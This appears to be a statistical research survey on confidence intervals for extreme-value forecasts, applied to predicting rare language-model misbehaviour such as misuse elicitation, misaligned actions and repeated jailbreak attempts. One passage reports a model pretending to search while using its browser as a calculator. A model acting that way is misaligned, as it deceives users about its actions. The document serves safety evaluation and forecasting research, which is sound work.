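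A stricter version would put about 93 whole requests in the evaluation set and the other 216 in the deployment set. Anglin recommends this kind of split when a classifier will be used on people who aren't in the test data, and an ordinary split otherwise. A developer forecasting rare behaviors faces the same choice, and should resample by query if users will repeat the tested requests in new words, and by request if they will make new requests.

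## What simulation studies show about coverage

For an exponential tail, the chi-square distribution gives the coverage of most of these intervals without any simulation. When the tail shape is also unknown, no such formula exists and the theorems apply only to large samples, so researchers have to measure coverage by simulation.

### How to read a coverage study

A coverage study has four steps, and researchers repeat the last three hundreds or thousands of times:

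1. Choose a distribution with a known tail and calculate the true value of the target, such as the level that one observation in 100,000 exceeds.
2. Draw a sample of the size an analyst would have.
3. Compute each interval from that sample alone.
4. Record whether the true value lies inside the interval, above its upper limit or below its lower limit.

If the true coverage is $c$ and the study has $R$ repetitions, the standard error of the measured coverage is

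$$\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{R}}.$$

For $c=95\%$ and 1,000 repetitions, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points, which gives the earlier range of 93.6% to 96.4%. The margin of ±1.4 points grows to ±4.3 with 100 repetitions and shrinks to ±0.6 with 5,000. One-sided miss rates are noisier relative to their size. A correct 97.5% upper limit fails 25 times in 1,000 on average, but any number from 15 to 35 would be unremarkable.

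Comparisons between methods are more precise when all of them use the same samples. For an exponential tail, the parametric percentile bound is too low in 11.5% of studies and the exact bound in 5%. The standard error of this difference is 1.2 percentage points with 1,000 separate samples for each bound, but 0.8 if both bounds use the same 1,000 samples, because only the samples on which they disagree add noise.

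Studies also differ in how far they extrapolate. One convenient measure is the extrapolation factor, which is the target's return period divided by the length of the record. In the running example, the developer has 1,000 queries and the target is the 1-in-100,000 level, so the factor is 100. For a 100-year flood estimated from 50 years of data, it is only 2.

### Bootstrap intervals and the estimator behind them

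The largest of these comparisons, *Coverage probability of bootstrap confidence intervals in heavy-tailed frequency models* (Kyselý, 2009), concerns heavy rainfall. Kyselý drew 5,000 samples for each setting, with 20 to 100 values per sample and tail shapes from 0.1 to 0.4. The target was the 100-year level, so the extrapolation factor ranged from 1 to 5. He fitted each tail by L-moments, which match weighted averages of the sorted data to their theoretical values, and computed percentile intervals from 1,000 bootstrap samples.

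With 20 excesses from a generalized Pareto tail of shape 0.4, the nonparametric bootstrap's 95% interval contained the true level in only 63% of samples, and the parametric bootstrap's in 81%. With 100 excesses, coverage rose to 82% and 90%. Coverage was better for lighter tails, but neither bootstrap reached 95% in any setting. Kyselý adds that BCa intervals usually did better than percentile intervals in earlier comparisons, including his own from 2008, but still fell short of their stated coverage.

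The same study also tested the intervals when the fitted model was wrong. Kyselý drew data from a generalized logistic distribution but fitted a generalized extreme value distribution, which is related to it. For a tail shape of 0.1, the parametric bootstrap's coverage fell from 78% to 73% as the sample grew from 20 values to 100, because the interval narrowed around a biased estimate. The fitted 100-year level averaged 82 mm, while the true level was 88 mm. The nonparametric bootstrap did better here with 100 values, at 78% coverage.

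Kyselý also applied both bootstraps to 45 years of rainfall at 175 Czech stations. On average, the width of the 90% interval for the 100-year daily rainfall was 66% of the estimate with the parametric bootstrap and 50% with the nonparametric one. At one station, however, the nonparametric interval was much wider than the parametric one, because some resamples contained a July 1998 storm several times. That storm dropped 163 mm in a day, almost twice the station's second-highest reading of 83 mm.

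Caires (2007), in *Extreme wave statistics*, extrapolated much farther, to the wave height that the sea exceeds once in 10,000 years. The study supports the design of Dutch sea defenses. Caires fitted a generalized Pareto tail to 157 storm peaks, treated the fitted tail as the truth, and drew 1,000 samples of each size from it. The tail's shape parameter is −0.13, which is also the local shape of a normal distribution at the 1-in-100 level. The storm-peak fit and Caires's separate fit to annual maxima together imply about seven peaks a year above the threshold. A sample of 50 peaks therefore represents about seven years, and the extrapolation factor is about 1,400.

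When Caires fitted these samples by maximum likelihood, the nonparametric percentile interval covered the true wave height 80% to 81% of the time with 50 peaks, and the parametric one 75% to 76%. Nearly every interval that missed was too low. The true value was above the parametric interval's upper limit in about a quarter of samples, ten times the nominal 2.5%. When the shape is known to be zero, the chi-square calculation gives the same parametric percentile interval 94% coverage at 50 points, so most of the shortfall comes from estimating the shape.

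The estimator matters as much as the choice of bootstrap. Caires repeated the exercise with probability-weighted moments, which are equivalent to L-moments, and coverage rose to 92% for the nonparametric bootstrap and 94% to 95% for the parametric one. Because maximum likelihood tends to underestimate the shape in small samples, a bootstrap starts from a tail that is already too short, and refitting shortens it again. Shifting all the bootstrap estimates so that their average equals the original estimate raised the parametric interval's coverage from about 75% to 85%. This shift removes the bias added by refitting but not the bias in the original estimate.

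Kyselý also used moments and still found poor coverage, so they do not work in every case. Tail shape probably explains why his results differ from Caires's. With 20 excesses, his shape estimates averaged 0.30 when the true value was 0.4, but 0.06 when it was 0.1, so the bias shrinks as the tail gets lighter. Caires simulated a slightly bounded tail, which is a favorable case, and recommends moments with the shifted nonparametric bootstrap only for sample sizes and tails like those in the study.

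Shape and estimator together also explain why two studies seem to disagree about the percentile bootstrap. Kyselý found that it did best in light tails, but *Confidence Intervals for Exceedance Probabilities with Application to Extreme Ship Motions* (Glotzer, Pipiras and colleagues, 2017) found that it did worst there. In the 2017 study, with 50 excesses, its intervals contained the true value in 66% to 74% of samples when the shape was −0.1, and in 88% to 90% when the shape was 0.6. That study used maximum likelihood, whose bias is probably larger relative to its random error when the tail is light.

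Glotzer and colleagues suggest another cause of low coverage, which is that their target, the probability of exceeding a fixed level, can't fall below zero. But a percentile interval for this probability misses in exactly the same samples as one for the matching quantile, because a refitted tail overestimates the probability only when it also overestimates the quantile. Caires's maximum likelihood results show low coverage for a quantile, which suggests that the estimator is the cause instead.

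Studies of small samples otherwise agree that an accurate bootstrap is hard to find. Tajvidi (2004), in *Confidence intervals and accuracy estimation for heavy-tailed generalized Pareto distributions*, compared several standard bootstraps and found none satisfactory. Gilleland, in *Bootstrap methods for statistical inference. Part ii*, discusses the same difficulty for extremes.

### Likelihood intervals

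Profile likelihood did better in these studies, especially at the upper limit, which is the one that matters for safety. With 50 peaks, its coverage in Caires was only 87%, but the misses were split evenly between the two sides, with the true wave height above the upper limit in 6% of samples. The textbook symmetric interval also had 87% coverage, but the true height was above its upper limit in 13% of samples. Profile intervals were wider, averaging 14 times the true value, compared with three to four times for the parametric bootstrap, although a few enormous intervals can dominate such an average.

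Glotzer and colleagues report better results for the same method. They drew 500 samples of 50 or 100 excesses from tails with shape parameters of −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and tested quantiles exceeded by between one in 10,000 and one in a million excesses. Intervals based on the profile likelihood of the quantile contained the true value in 92% to 96% of samples in every setting.

The most likely cause of the gap between 87% and these figures is the computation. The two studies overlap in sample size, tail shape and distance, so these can't explain the gap, and neither can random error. In Caires, coverage was still only 91% with 250 peaks, almost six standard errors below 95%, although the chi-square approximation should be good with that many.

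Glotzer and colleagues also found that coverage can depend heavily on how the interval is computed. When they profiled the exceedance probability directly, coverage at a shape of −0.1 fell to between 72% and 78% with 50 excesses. In theory this is identical to profiling the quantile, since every tail that gives a level the probability $p$ also has that level as its $p$-quantile. But if the best-fitting tail ends below the target, the estimated probability is exactly zero, and the formula they used for the scale can't represent such a tail. A developer should profile the quantile and check what the program does when the fitted tail is bounded.

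Tajvidi improved the likelihood intervals with a Bartlett correction, which rescales the likelihood ratio so that its average matches that of the chi-square distribution. For an exponential tail with nine gaps, the factor is 1.0185, which raises the cutoff from 3.84 to 3.91. In Tajvidi's simulations of generalized Pareto tails, the correction brought small-sample coverage closer to the stated level, and the intervals were at most as long on average as the bootstrap's.

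So far the excesses followed the fitted model exactly. Glotzer and colleagues also tried distributions that approach a generalized Pareto tail only gradually. They drew 2,000 values at a time and let a program choose the threshold, which left between 123 and 221 excesses on average. For the 1-in-100,000 and 1-in-a-million levels, the profile interval's coverage was:

- 93% to 95% for two Weibull distributions, one with a heavier tail than the exponential and one with a lighter tail
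- 92% to 93% for a Burr distribution, which has a power-law tail
- 89% to 91% for a reversed Burr distribution, which has an upper limit.

These figures are far better than the 51% to 75% that Murphy and colleagues found for 2,000 normal values when they ignored the uncertainty in the threshold. The lighter Weibull tail bends much as the normal tail does, so the shape of the data probably doesn't explain the difference. The studies also used different intervals and rules for choosing the threshold. Glotzer and colleagues used the highest of four automatically chosen thresholds, which limits the bias, and a profile interval extends farther upward than a bootstrap interval.

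Glotzer and colleagues then replaced the mathematical distribution with a physical simulator. They computed 115,000 hours of a ship's motion in heavy seas, in which 30 rolls exceeded 60 degrees. They predicted the rate of such rolls from each of 100 records of 100 hours. The profile interval contained the rate observed in the long simulation for 96 of the 100 records. In three similar tests, on another heading and on pitch instead of roll, the figures were 89, 100 and 98. These percentages have standard errors of about two or three points. The intervals were wide, and in the 60-degree case the upper limit was typically about 25 times the true rate.

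### Credible intervals

Fewer studies examine Bayesian coverage, and most focus on large samples. They usually test two versions of a 95% interval. *Empirical Bayes inference for the block maxima method* (2022) defines both for extreme quantiles. The asymmetric version runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the posterior. The symmetric version is the posterior mean plus or minus 1.96 posterior standard deviations.

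*Asymptotic theory for Bayesian inference and prediction* (2023) tests both versions on the 1-in-1,000 level of nine distributions, three each with heavy, Gumbel-type and bounded tails. Coverage came closer to 95% as the samples and the number of excesses grew. The symmetric interval covered more than necessary for bounded tails and was slightly too large for the other two kinds. Results were least accurate for regions meant to contain the shape and scale together.

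Only *Quasi-conjugate Bayes estimates for GPD parameters and application to heavy tails modelling* (2011) tests fits to fewer than ten excesses, using between 5 and 495. It reports that its 90% credible intervals were very accurate for the Fréchet distribution, which has a power-law tail. For the log-gamma distribution, they covered the extreme quantile well but not the tail shape. Each setting had only 100 simulated datasets, so the standard error of the estimated coverage is about three percentage points, and a method with 85% coverage could easily appear to have 90%. All the tails were heavy, so the study doesn't show how the intervals behave when the shape parameter is near zero.

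Carl and colleagues' unadjusted posterior had 93% coverage when fitted to 25 values with independent errors. *Asymptotic theory for the likelihood-based block maxima method in time series* (2025) finds that, for dependent data, a naive posterior for the extremal index also has poor coverage and needs adjustment.

With ten data points, the choice of prior could change any of these results. One family of priors in *Statistical Prediction of Peaks Over a Threshold* centers the prior for the scale on an estimate from the same data. This counts the data twice, which makes no difference in a large sample but would make the interval too narrow with nine gaps, unless the prior is very wide. The same paper describes the accuracy of Bayesian forecasts as only partially understood.

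### The results side by side

The table gives results for 95% intervals from each study's smallest samples, with Kyselý's largest samples for comparison. "Moments" means L-moments or probability-weighted moments, and all the bootstrap intervals are percentile intervals. Kyselý's figures are for generalized Pareto data.

| Method | Study | Tail shape | Points fitted | Extrapolation factor | Coverage | Truth above upper limit |
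|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonparametric bootstrap, moments | Kyselý | 0.1 to 0.4 | 20 | 5 | 63% to 78% | Not reported |
| Nonparametric bootstrap, moments | Kyselý | 0.1 to 0.4 | 100 | 1 | 82% to 90% | Not reported |
| Parametric bootstrap, moments | Kyselý | 0.1 to 0.4 | 20 | 5 | 81% to 88% | Not reported |
| Parametric bootstrap, moments | Kyselý | 0.1 to 0.4 | 100 | 1 | 90% to 92% | Not reported |
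| Nonparametric bootstrap, maximum likelihood | Caires | −0.13 | 50 | 1,400 | 80% to 81% | 19% to 20% |
| Parametric bootstrap, maximum likelihood | Caires | −0.13 | 50 | 1,400 | 75% to 76% | 24% to 25% |
| Nonparametric bootstrap, moments | Caires | −0.13 | 50 | 1,400 | 92% | 6% to 7% |
| Parametric bootstrap, moments | Caires | −0.13 | 50 | 1,400 | 94% to 95% | 5% to 6% |
| Bootstrap, maximum likelihood | Glotzer and colleagues | −0.1 to 0.6 | 50 | 200 to 20,000 | 66% to 90% | Not reported |
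| Profile likelihood | Caires | −0.13 | 50 | 1,400 | 87% | 6% |
| Profile likelihood of the quantile | Glotzer and colleagues | −0.1 to 0.6 | 50 | 200 to 20,000 | 92% to 96% | Not reported |
| Posterior, unadjusted | Carl and colleagues | Not stated | 25 | 1 | 93% | Not reported |
| Nonparametric bootstrap, moments, annual maxima | Caires | −0.16 | 10 | 1,000 | 98% to 99% | 1% to 2% |
| Parametric bootstrap, moments, annual maxima | Caires | −0.16 | 10 | 1,000 | 94% to 95% | 5% to 6% |
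| Symmetric interval, moments, annual maxima | Caires | −0.16 | 10 | 1,000 | 84% | 0% |

Long extrapolations did not by themselves reduce coverage. In Glotzer and colleagues' study, the profile interval did about as well at one in a million as at one in 10,000. Kyselý found that the parametric bootstrap's coverage was nearly constant from the 5-year to the 200-year level, as long as the model was right. In *Effect of extrapolation on coverage accuracy of prediction intervals*, Hall, Peng and Tajvidi conclude from theory that predictions can reach exponentially far into the future without serious error. A longer extrapolation mainly widens the interval when the model is right, but coverage falls with distance when the model is wrong, as it did for Kyselý's logistic data and Murphy and colleagues' normal data.

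### From these studies to ten elicitation scores

The last three rows of the table have the right number of points and extrapolate ten times as far as the running example, but their coverage is less reassuring than it looks. With ten annual maxima from a single population, the nonparametric bootstrap had 98% to 99% coverage. In Kyselý, it had 74% coverage with 20 maxima from a tail with shape 0.1, even though the extrapolation was much shorter. The higher coverage probably reflects the single population's bounded tail more than the method. The parametric intervals for that population were also very wide, averaging roughly 70 m for a true 10,000-year wave height of about 9.8 m.

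The Gumbel-tail method fixes the tail shape at zero and fits a least-squares line to log ranks. All these studies instead estimate the shape, and none of them fits such a line. Glotzer and colleagues did something comparable to fixing the shape when they fixed the maximum angle to which a ship can pitch, which also left only one parameter to estimate and substantially reduced the uncertainty. They had physical reasons for that limit, whereas Jones and colleagues support a zero shape in elicitation scores with an analogy to scaling laws and some plots.

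We can calculate how assuming the wrong tail affects coverage. Suppose the ten highest of 1,000 scores come from a generalized Pareto tail, but the developer assumes an exponential one and uses the mean excess with its exact chi-square interval. The table gives the approximate coverage of the 95% interval for $Q(n)$ and, in parentheses, the share of evaluations in which the true value is above the upper limit.

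| True tail shape | $n=10{,}000$ | $n=100{,}000$ | $n=1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 89% (under 1%) | 70% (under 1%) | 47% (under 1%) |
| −0.1 | 94% (1%) | 89% (under 1%) | 81% (under 1%) |
| 0 | 95% (2.5%) | 95% (2.5%) | 95% (2.5%) |
| 0.1 | 92% (7%) | 88% (11%) | 81% (19%) |
| 0.2 | 84% (15%) | 65% (35%) | 38% (62%) |

A shape of 0.1 is well within the ordinary range in rainfall studies, and ten scores are too few to distinguish it from zero. At $n=100{,}000$, it raises the rate of underestimates from 2.5% to 11%. At a shape of 0.2, the interval's upper limit is too low in about a third of evaluations. The corrected bootstrap, likelihood and Bayesian intervals for an exponential tail would fail about as often.

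The simulated tails are based on waves, rain and ships, and the studies don't show which row of the table describes a language model. Most of the simulations also assume that observations are independent and measured without error, and that the analyst knows the correct threshold for the tail.

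## What tests on language models show

A test on a language model can show what kind of tail its elicitation scores have if someone scores enough queries to know the true value at deployment size. Jones and colleagues did this for their own forecasts, but they checked a single number each time, so their results show how large the errors were but not how often an interval would have contained the true value.

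### How far off the forecasts were

The main test covered 19 misuse targets, ten chemical and nine biological. For each target, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries and measured the probability that a model would give one specific harmful answer. The four models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model behind each. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

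Forecast error is the absolute difference between the base-10 logarithms of the forecast and the actual worst-query risk. The Gumbel-tail method was off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. The log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, was off by 2.4, a factor of about 240. Gumbel-tail forecasts fell within one order of magnitude of the actual risk 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to forecast the worst-query risk among 90,000.

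If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude and the 72% of errors below 1 describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average. An interval that suits the typical forecast would therefore be far too narrow for more than a quarter of the forecasts.

The other tests used different models, behaviors and targets.

| What was forecast | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
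|---|---|---|
| Misuse: worst-query risk | 1.67 | 2.37 |
| Misuse: behavior frequency | 0.80 | 3.66 |
| Misuse: aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.29 | 2.52 |
| Misuse: worst-query risk, estimated from sampled answers | 0.17 | Not available |
| Misaligned actions: worst-query risk, single questions | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: worst-query risk, sets of ten questions | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Misaligned actions: behavior frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

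The worst-query error of 0.06 for single questions doesn't mean that those tails were almost thirty times easier to extrapolate than the misuse tails. Since $\log_{10}p=-e^{-\psi}/\ln 10$, a small error $\delta$ in the score changes the logarithm of the probability by about

$$|\log_{10}p|\times\delta.$$

A score error of 0.1 corresponds to an error of one order of magnitude in $p$ when $p$ is $10^{-10}$, but only 0.03 orders when $p$ is 0.5. The same score error therefore means a much larger relative error in probability for one exact harmful sentence, which a model is very unlikely to produce, than for an answer to a two-choice question, which often has a sizable probability. Coverage avoids this problem because an interval contains the true value on the score scale exactly when it does on the probability scale.

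The behavior-frequency test is the most informative for intervals because it separates error that varies between evaluation sets from error that they share. Jones and colleagues drew 1,000 random evaluation sets for each misuse target and made a forecast from each set. Individual forecasts were off by 0.80 orders of magnitude, a factor of 6.3. Averaging the forecasts across sets reduced the error to 0.38 orders of magnitude, a factor of 2.4. An interval based on sampling variation can account for the error that averaging removed. The remaining error is mostly shared by the evaluation sets, and it hardly shrank with more queries, from 0.40 at 100 queries to 0.37 at 1,000. Intervals that narrowed as the evaluation grew would therefore have been increasingly likely to miss the true value.

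Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to decide whether a tester with a fixed budget should write harmful queries with a cheap model or a more expensive one. Across 223 settings, choosing by the forecasts was right 63% of the time, while always choosing the more common winner would have been right 54% of the time. Accuracy rose to 79% when the two options differed by more than two orders of magnitude. A developer comparing two forecasts needs an interval for their difference, since the point forecasts alone don't show whether the options really differ by that much.

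### Why half is the wrong benchmark

The Gumbel-tail forecasts for misuse were below the actual worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal baseline. For single questions about misaligned actions, the Gumbel-tail forecasts were too low in 24% of cases. Jones and colleagues remark that an unbiased method should underestimate half the time. By that standard, 34% suggests a modest upward bias.

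The method forecasts $Q(n)$, and the worst of $n$ queries exceeds $Q(n)$ about 63% of the time, so even a perfect forecast would underestimate that often. The misuse forecasts underestimate 29 percentage points less often than this, and the single-question forecasts 39 points less often. Measured against 50%, the gaps are 16 and 26 points, but that benchmark suits a forecast of the median worst query, which is $Q(1.44n)$.

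The bias is easier to judge when expressed as a shift in deployment size. A forecaster who knew the tail exactly and reported $Q(k)$ would underestimate the worst of $n$ queries with probability $1-e^{-n/k}$. This forecaster would have to report $Q(2.4n)$ to underestimate only 34% of the time, and $Q(3.7n)$ to underestimate only 24% of the time.

The log-normal baseline needs a separate benchmark because it forecasts the expected score of the worst query instead of $Q(n)$. The worst query exceeds its expected score about 43% of the time, so an unbiased forecast would be too low that often. The log-normal's rate of 72% is 29 points higher. By this measure the two methods were equally biased in opposite directions, although the log-normal's underestimates were also larger.

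Some of the Gumbel-tail bias may come from plotting plain ranks, if the published forecasts did so. When the tail is exactly exponential and the deployment is 100 times the size of the test, a forecast based on the mean excess would underestimate the worst query about 60% of the time, but a regression on plain ranks would do so less than 45% of the time. Plain ranks would then explain much of the gap between 63% and 34% without any bend in the tail. The 24% for single questions is harder to explain this way and may reflect tails that bend downward.

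These shares don't measure the coverage of an interval. If a developer had used the misuse forecast as an upper limit for the worst query, the limit would have held 66% of the time. But the forecast had no stated confidence level, and the 66% figure doesn't show how much higher a 97.5% limit would need to be.

### One trial at the longest distances

Jones and colleagues got several trials from one pool by splitting it into as many separate groups of $m+n$ queries as it could hold. A pool of 100,000 queries holds nine groups at $n=10{,}000$, four at 20,000, three at 30,000, two at 40,000 and only one from 50,000 upward. The published results fit this, since at 50,000 and above every share of underestimates for single questions is a whole number out of 109, close to the 107 questions the appendix lists.

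With one trial per target, a coverage estimate for that target can only be 0% or 100%. Pooling the 19 targets and four models gives 76 forecasts at each combination of $m$ and $n$. If all 76 were independent, a coverage of 95% would have a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but the four models answered the same queries, so their results are probably correlated. If only the 19 targets count as independent, the standard error is 5 points. For an interval method that succeeded on 18 of 19 targets, the Clopper-Pearson interval for the true coverage runs from 74% to 99.9%.

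Adding the results for different deployment sizes wouldn't solve this, because each size divides the same pool again. The same caution applies to the 86% figure from $n=90{,}000$. Its standard error is 4 percentage points if all 76 forecasts are independent and 8 if only the targets are independent.

Jones and colleagues write that forecasts get worse as the deployment grows, yet in the misuse tests with 100 test queries, the average error drops from 1.87 at $n=80{,}000$ to 1.33 at $n=90{,}000$. Adding 10,000 queries is very unlikely to have made forecasting that much easier. The drop may be due to chance. It may also be because the researchers removed queries containing the answer's keyword, which could have left some targets with too few queries for the largest size.

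In a smaller test, closer to practice, Jones and colleagues sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the relevant keyword. The forecasts had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for a baseline that used the highest probability in the evaluation set as its forecast. When no evaluation query had a probability above 0.5 but a deployment query did, the forecast was also above 0.5 in 75% of cases. The largest deployment size equaled the total number of queries, 10,000, so this test leaves even less room for repeated trials.

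### Forecasts over repeated attempts

A second group of tests forecasts the share of tasks a model will solve within $T$ attempts, the problem Singh and Singh studied.

In Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, the starting point is a puzzle. For one task with success probability $p$, the chance of failing every time is $(1-p)^T$, which falls exponentially. Averaged over many tasks, however, the success rate often follows a power law:

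$$-\log(\text{average success rate})\approx a\,T^{-b}.$$

The power law comes from a small group of tasks with very low success probabilities $p$. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the power law with exponent $b$ holds for large $T$ if and only if the density of $p$ near zero behaves like $p^{\,b-1}$. Without enough hard tasks, the power law disappears. In repeated attempts to jailbreak Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, every prompt succeeded within the budget, and the curve fell faster than any power law.

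This suggests two ways to estimate $b$. The usual method fits a least-squares line to the success rates at different numbers of attempts, with both axes on log scales. The distributional method fits a distribution to the tasks' success probabilities and derives the exponent from it. Schaeffer and colleagues compared the two on artificial data with a known exponent. The distributional method had about one-tenth the relative error, or needed 100 to 10,000 times fewer attempts for the same accuracy. Errors in the exponent matter more the further a forecast extends beyond the data. If the true exponent is 0.3 and the forecast is for 100 times as many attempts as were measured, a 10% error in the exponent changes the forecast by about 15%, and a 100% error changes it by a factor of four.

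On real data from 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful prompts, the two estimates agreed closely when both used all available attempts. The true exponent is unknown for these data, so the agreement does not show that either estimate is right.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) explain why least squares does poorly in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. The success rates for different numbers of attempts come from the same samples, so they are not separate observations. For a single task with some successes and some failures, the estimated success rate at one number of attempts determines all the others. A curve with 100 points then contains one piece of information, the number of successes. The sorted scores in the Gumbel-tail fit are less redundant because the nine gaps between them are independent.

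The points also have unequal variances. For a task with a 1% success probability and 100 attempts, the formulas from Kazdan and colleagues give a standard deviation of 0.01 for the success rate at one attempt and 0.48 at 100 attempts. Relative to the rates, these errors are 100% and 76%, so the imbalance is mild on a log scale. The dependence between the points is probably the more serious flaw.

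Their replacement assumes that success probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The number of successes on each task then has a beta-binomial distribution, and maximum likelihood uses every count, including the zeros that would have no logarithm. The forecast share of unsolved tasks is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(1-p)^T\right]=\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+T)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}\approx\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,T^{-\alpha},$$

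where $B$ is the beta function and $\Gamma$ the gamma function. The fitted $\alpha$ is the exponent of the power law.

They also changed how the tester divides a fixed number of attempts among tasks. Each new attempt goes to a task with the fewest successes so far and, among those, to one with the fewest attempts. They show that, for a simple estimator, the ideal number of attempts on a task is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)^{2T-1}}$, where $p$ is the model's success rate per attempt and $T$ is the number of attempts in the forecast. This is largest at $p=1/(2T)$, so a tester forecasting results for 1,000 attempts should concentrate on tasks that the model solves about once in 2,000 tries. To forecast the worst query, the developer should instead take extra samples from the queries that fail most often.

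Kazdan and colleagues tested the combination on programming problems, mathematics problems and harmful prompts, with 10,000 recorded attempts per task as the reference. Their forecasts for 10 to 1,000 attempts were the most accurate across models and datasets. On the mathematics problems, they had the lowest mean squared error for nearly every number of attempts and every budget. The discretized distributional fit of Schaeffer and colleagues did better than unclipped regression but consistently underestimated success at large $T$, because it gave too much weight to very hard tasks. The two papers share several authors, who are partly correcting their own method.

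The comparison puts regression at an unnecessary disadvantage. The regression that Kazdan and colleagues write down models the logarithm of the success rate as a straight line in $\log T$, and it often predicted success rates above 1. The power law that Schaeffer and colleagues study takes a second logarithm of the success rate, which keeps every forecast below 1. The Gumbel-tail line has the same form, so these results don't show that its forecasts would be as bad as those of the simpler regression.

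Kazdan and colleagues draw error bars that cover 95% of their forecasts across bootstrap resamples. These error bars show how much the forecast varies, but the paper doesn't test how often they contain the true rate. In theory they could miss it, because with unlimited attempts on a fixed set of tasks, the forecast converges to the value under the best-fitting beta distribution, which may differ from the true value. The error bars would shrink around that value, and Singh and Singh's matching populations show that the success counts can't always reveal the error.

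### Measuring rare events directly

Developers can check a forecast of a rare behavior if they can measure the behavior's frequency without extrapolating. Angell and colleagues did this for the risk of single fixed queries. Two other methods measure how common a behavior is across queries.

RARETRAP, the method of Eshra and colleagues, starts with 1,000 random prompts and ranks the responses by severity. It keeps the most severe tenth, makes small random changes to those prompts, and accepts only changes that stay above the new severity threshold. Each round adds 900 responses and reaches events about ten times rarer. If the last round starts after three such steps and 23.3% of its responses reach the target, the estimated probability is

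$$0.1^3\times0.233=0.000233.$$

The rarest event measured, at about 1 in 4,300, was Claude Sonnet 4.6 writing at least 6,000 tokens in response to a random prompt. The estimate took 3,700 responses. Ordinary sampling with the same number of responses would have found no such event 42% of the time.

Eshra and colleagues checked RARETRAP against ordinary sampling by running it five times in each of four settings. In all four, the average of the five runs fell inside the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval calculated from the ordinary samples. Because those intervals describe the uncertainty in ordinary sampling, the check supports the accuracy of RARETRAP's estimate but doesn't test an interval around it. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities they compared.

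The prompts are also unlike what users write. Each is a string of 40 tokens, produced from random numbers using a small language model's vocabulary. Replacing that model with another changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe the results as controlled comparisons rather than rates to expect in deployment.

RARETRAP could still test the straight line. A developer could use the elicitation score as the measure of severity, fit the line to the ten highest of the first 1,000 scores, and forecast how often scores would exceed a high threshold. The later rounds would then measure that frequency. Reaching 1 in 100,000 would take about 4,600 scored prompts, although successive prompts are correlated and the method's accuracy at that frequency is unknown. Good agreement would support the line for these artificial prompts, but real queries may have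 a different tail.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last response, and had an unreleased model write a new one. A grading model then counted unwanted behaviors. After release, the researchers applied the same grading to real traffic, making this one of the few tests that compare predictions with an actual deployment.

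OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares predicted and actual rates across 60 combinations of behavior and model release. The rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale, and the median error was a factor of 1.5. Assuming that each behavior would stay as common as it was under the previous model was also a strong forecast. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this assumption on only 11 of 20 behaviors, but it did so on 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by at least half.

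The largest GPT-5.4 error was a factor of 21. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of a behavior in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, and the actual rate was 35.2. Sampling error can't explain the difference, because even if the prediction had come from two cases in only 100,000 responses, the upper limit of the Clopper-Pearson interval would have been about 7 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

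Jones and colleagues draw evaluation and deployment queries from one pool, so their tests exclude this kind of error. Every interval discussed so far also assumes that both sets of queries come from the same distribution. Williams and colleagues also found that, for the median behavior, rates varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, although changes to system prompts may have contributed. $Q(n)$ may therefore change while the forecast is in use.

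Counting cases in simulated conversations also has a limit. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviors rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues set a higher threshold, about 1 in 33,000, for finding new kinds of misbehavior. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would be absent from about 90% of simulations of one million conversations. For failures this rare, a developer must extrapolate or use a method that seeks out failures, but can still use deployment simulation to check the forecast at frequencies the simulation can measure.

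### A backtest for the intervals

None of these tests measures how often an interval around the Gumbel-tail forecast contains the true value. Such a test would take fairly little compute. The misuse experiments alone involve up to 7.6 million elicitation probabilities (19 targets, four models and 100,000 queries per target), but each comes from one pass through a model, and a researcher with access to them could reuse them without running any model again.

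The key is to treat each scored pool as the entire population. $Q(n)$ is then known, and in a pool of 100,000 queries $Q(10{,}000)$ is the tenth-highest score. The researcher can draw small evaluation sets from the pool as often as needed:

1. Draw 1,000 random evaluation sets of $m$ queries. Two sets of 1,000 queries share only ten on average, so the trials are nearly independent.
2. Compute every candidate interval for $Q(n)$ from each set. The candidates should include the printed regression error, the query bootstrap, the studentized parametric bootstrap, the profile likelihood with the shape fixed and free, and a Bayesian interval with a prior on the shape.
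3. Record the misses on each side and the width of the interval on the score scale.
4. Repeat this for several deployment sizes, and for every target and model.

Running a thousand trials on each pool gives a close estimate of coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value, while a single trial can only give 0% or 100%. The size of the pool limits how far the tested forecasts can extrapolate.

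| Queries tested | Deployment size | Extrapolation factor | Pool in which $Q(n)$ is the tenth-highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

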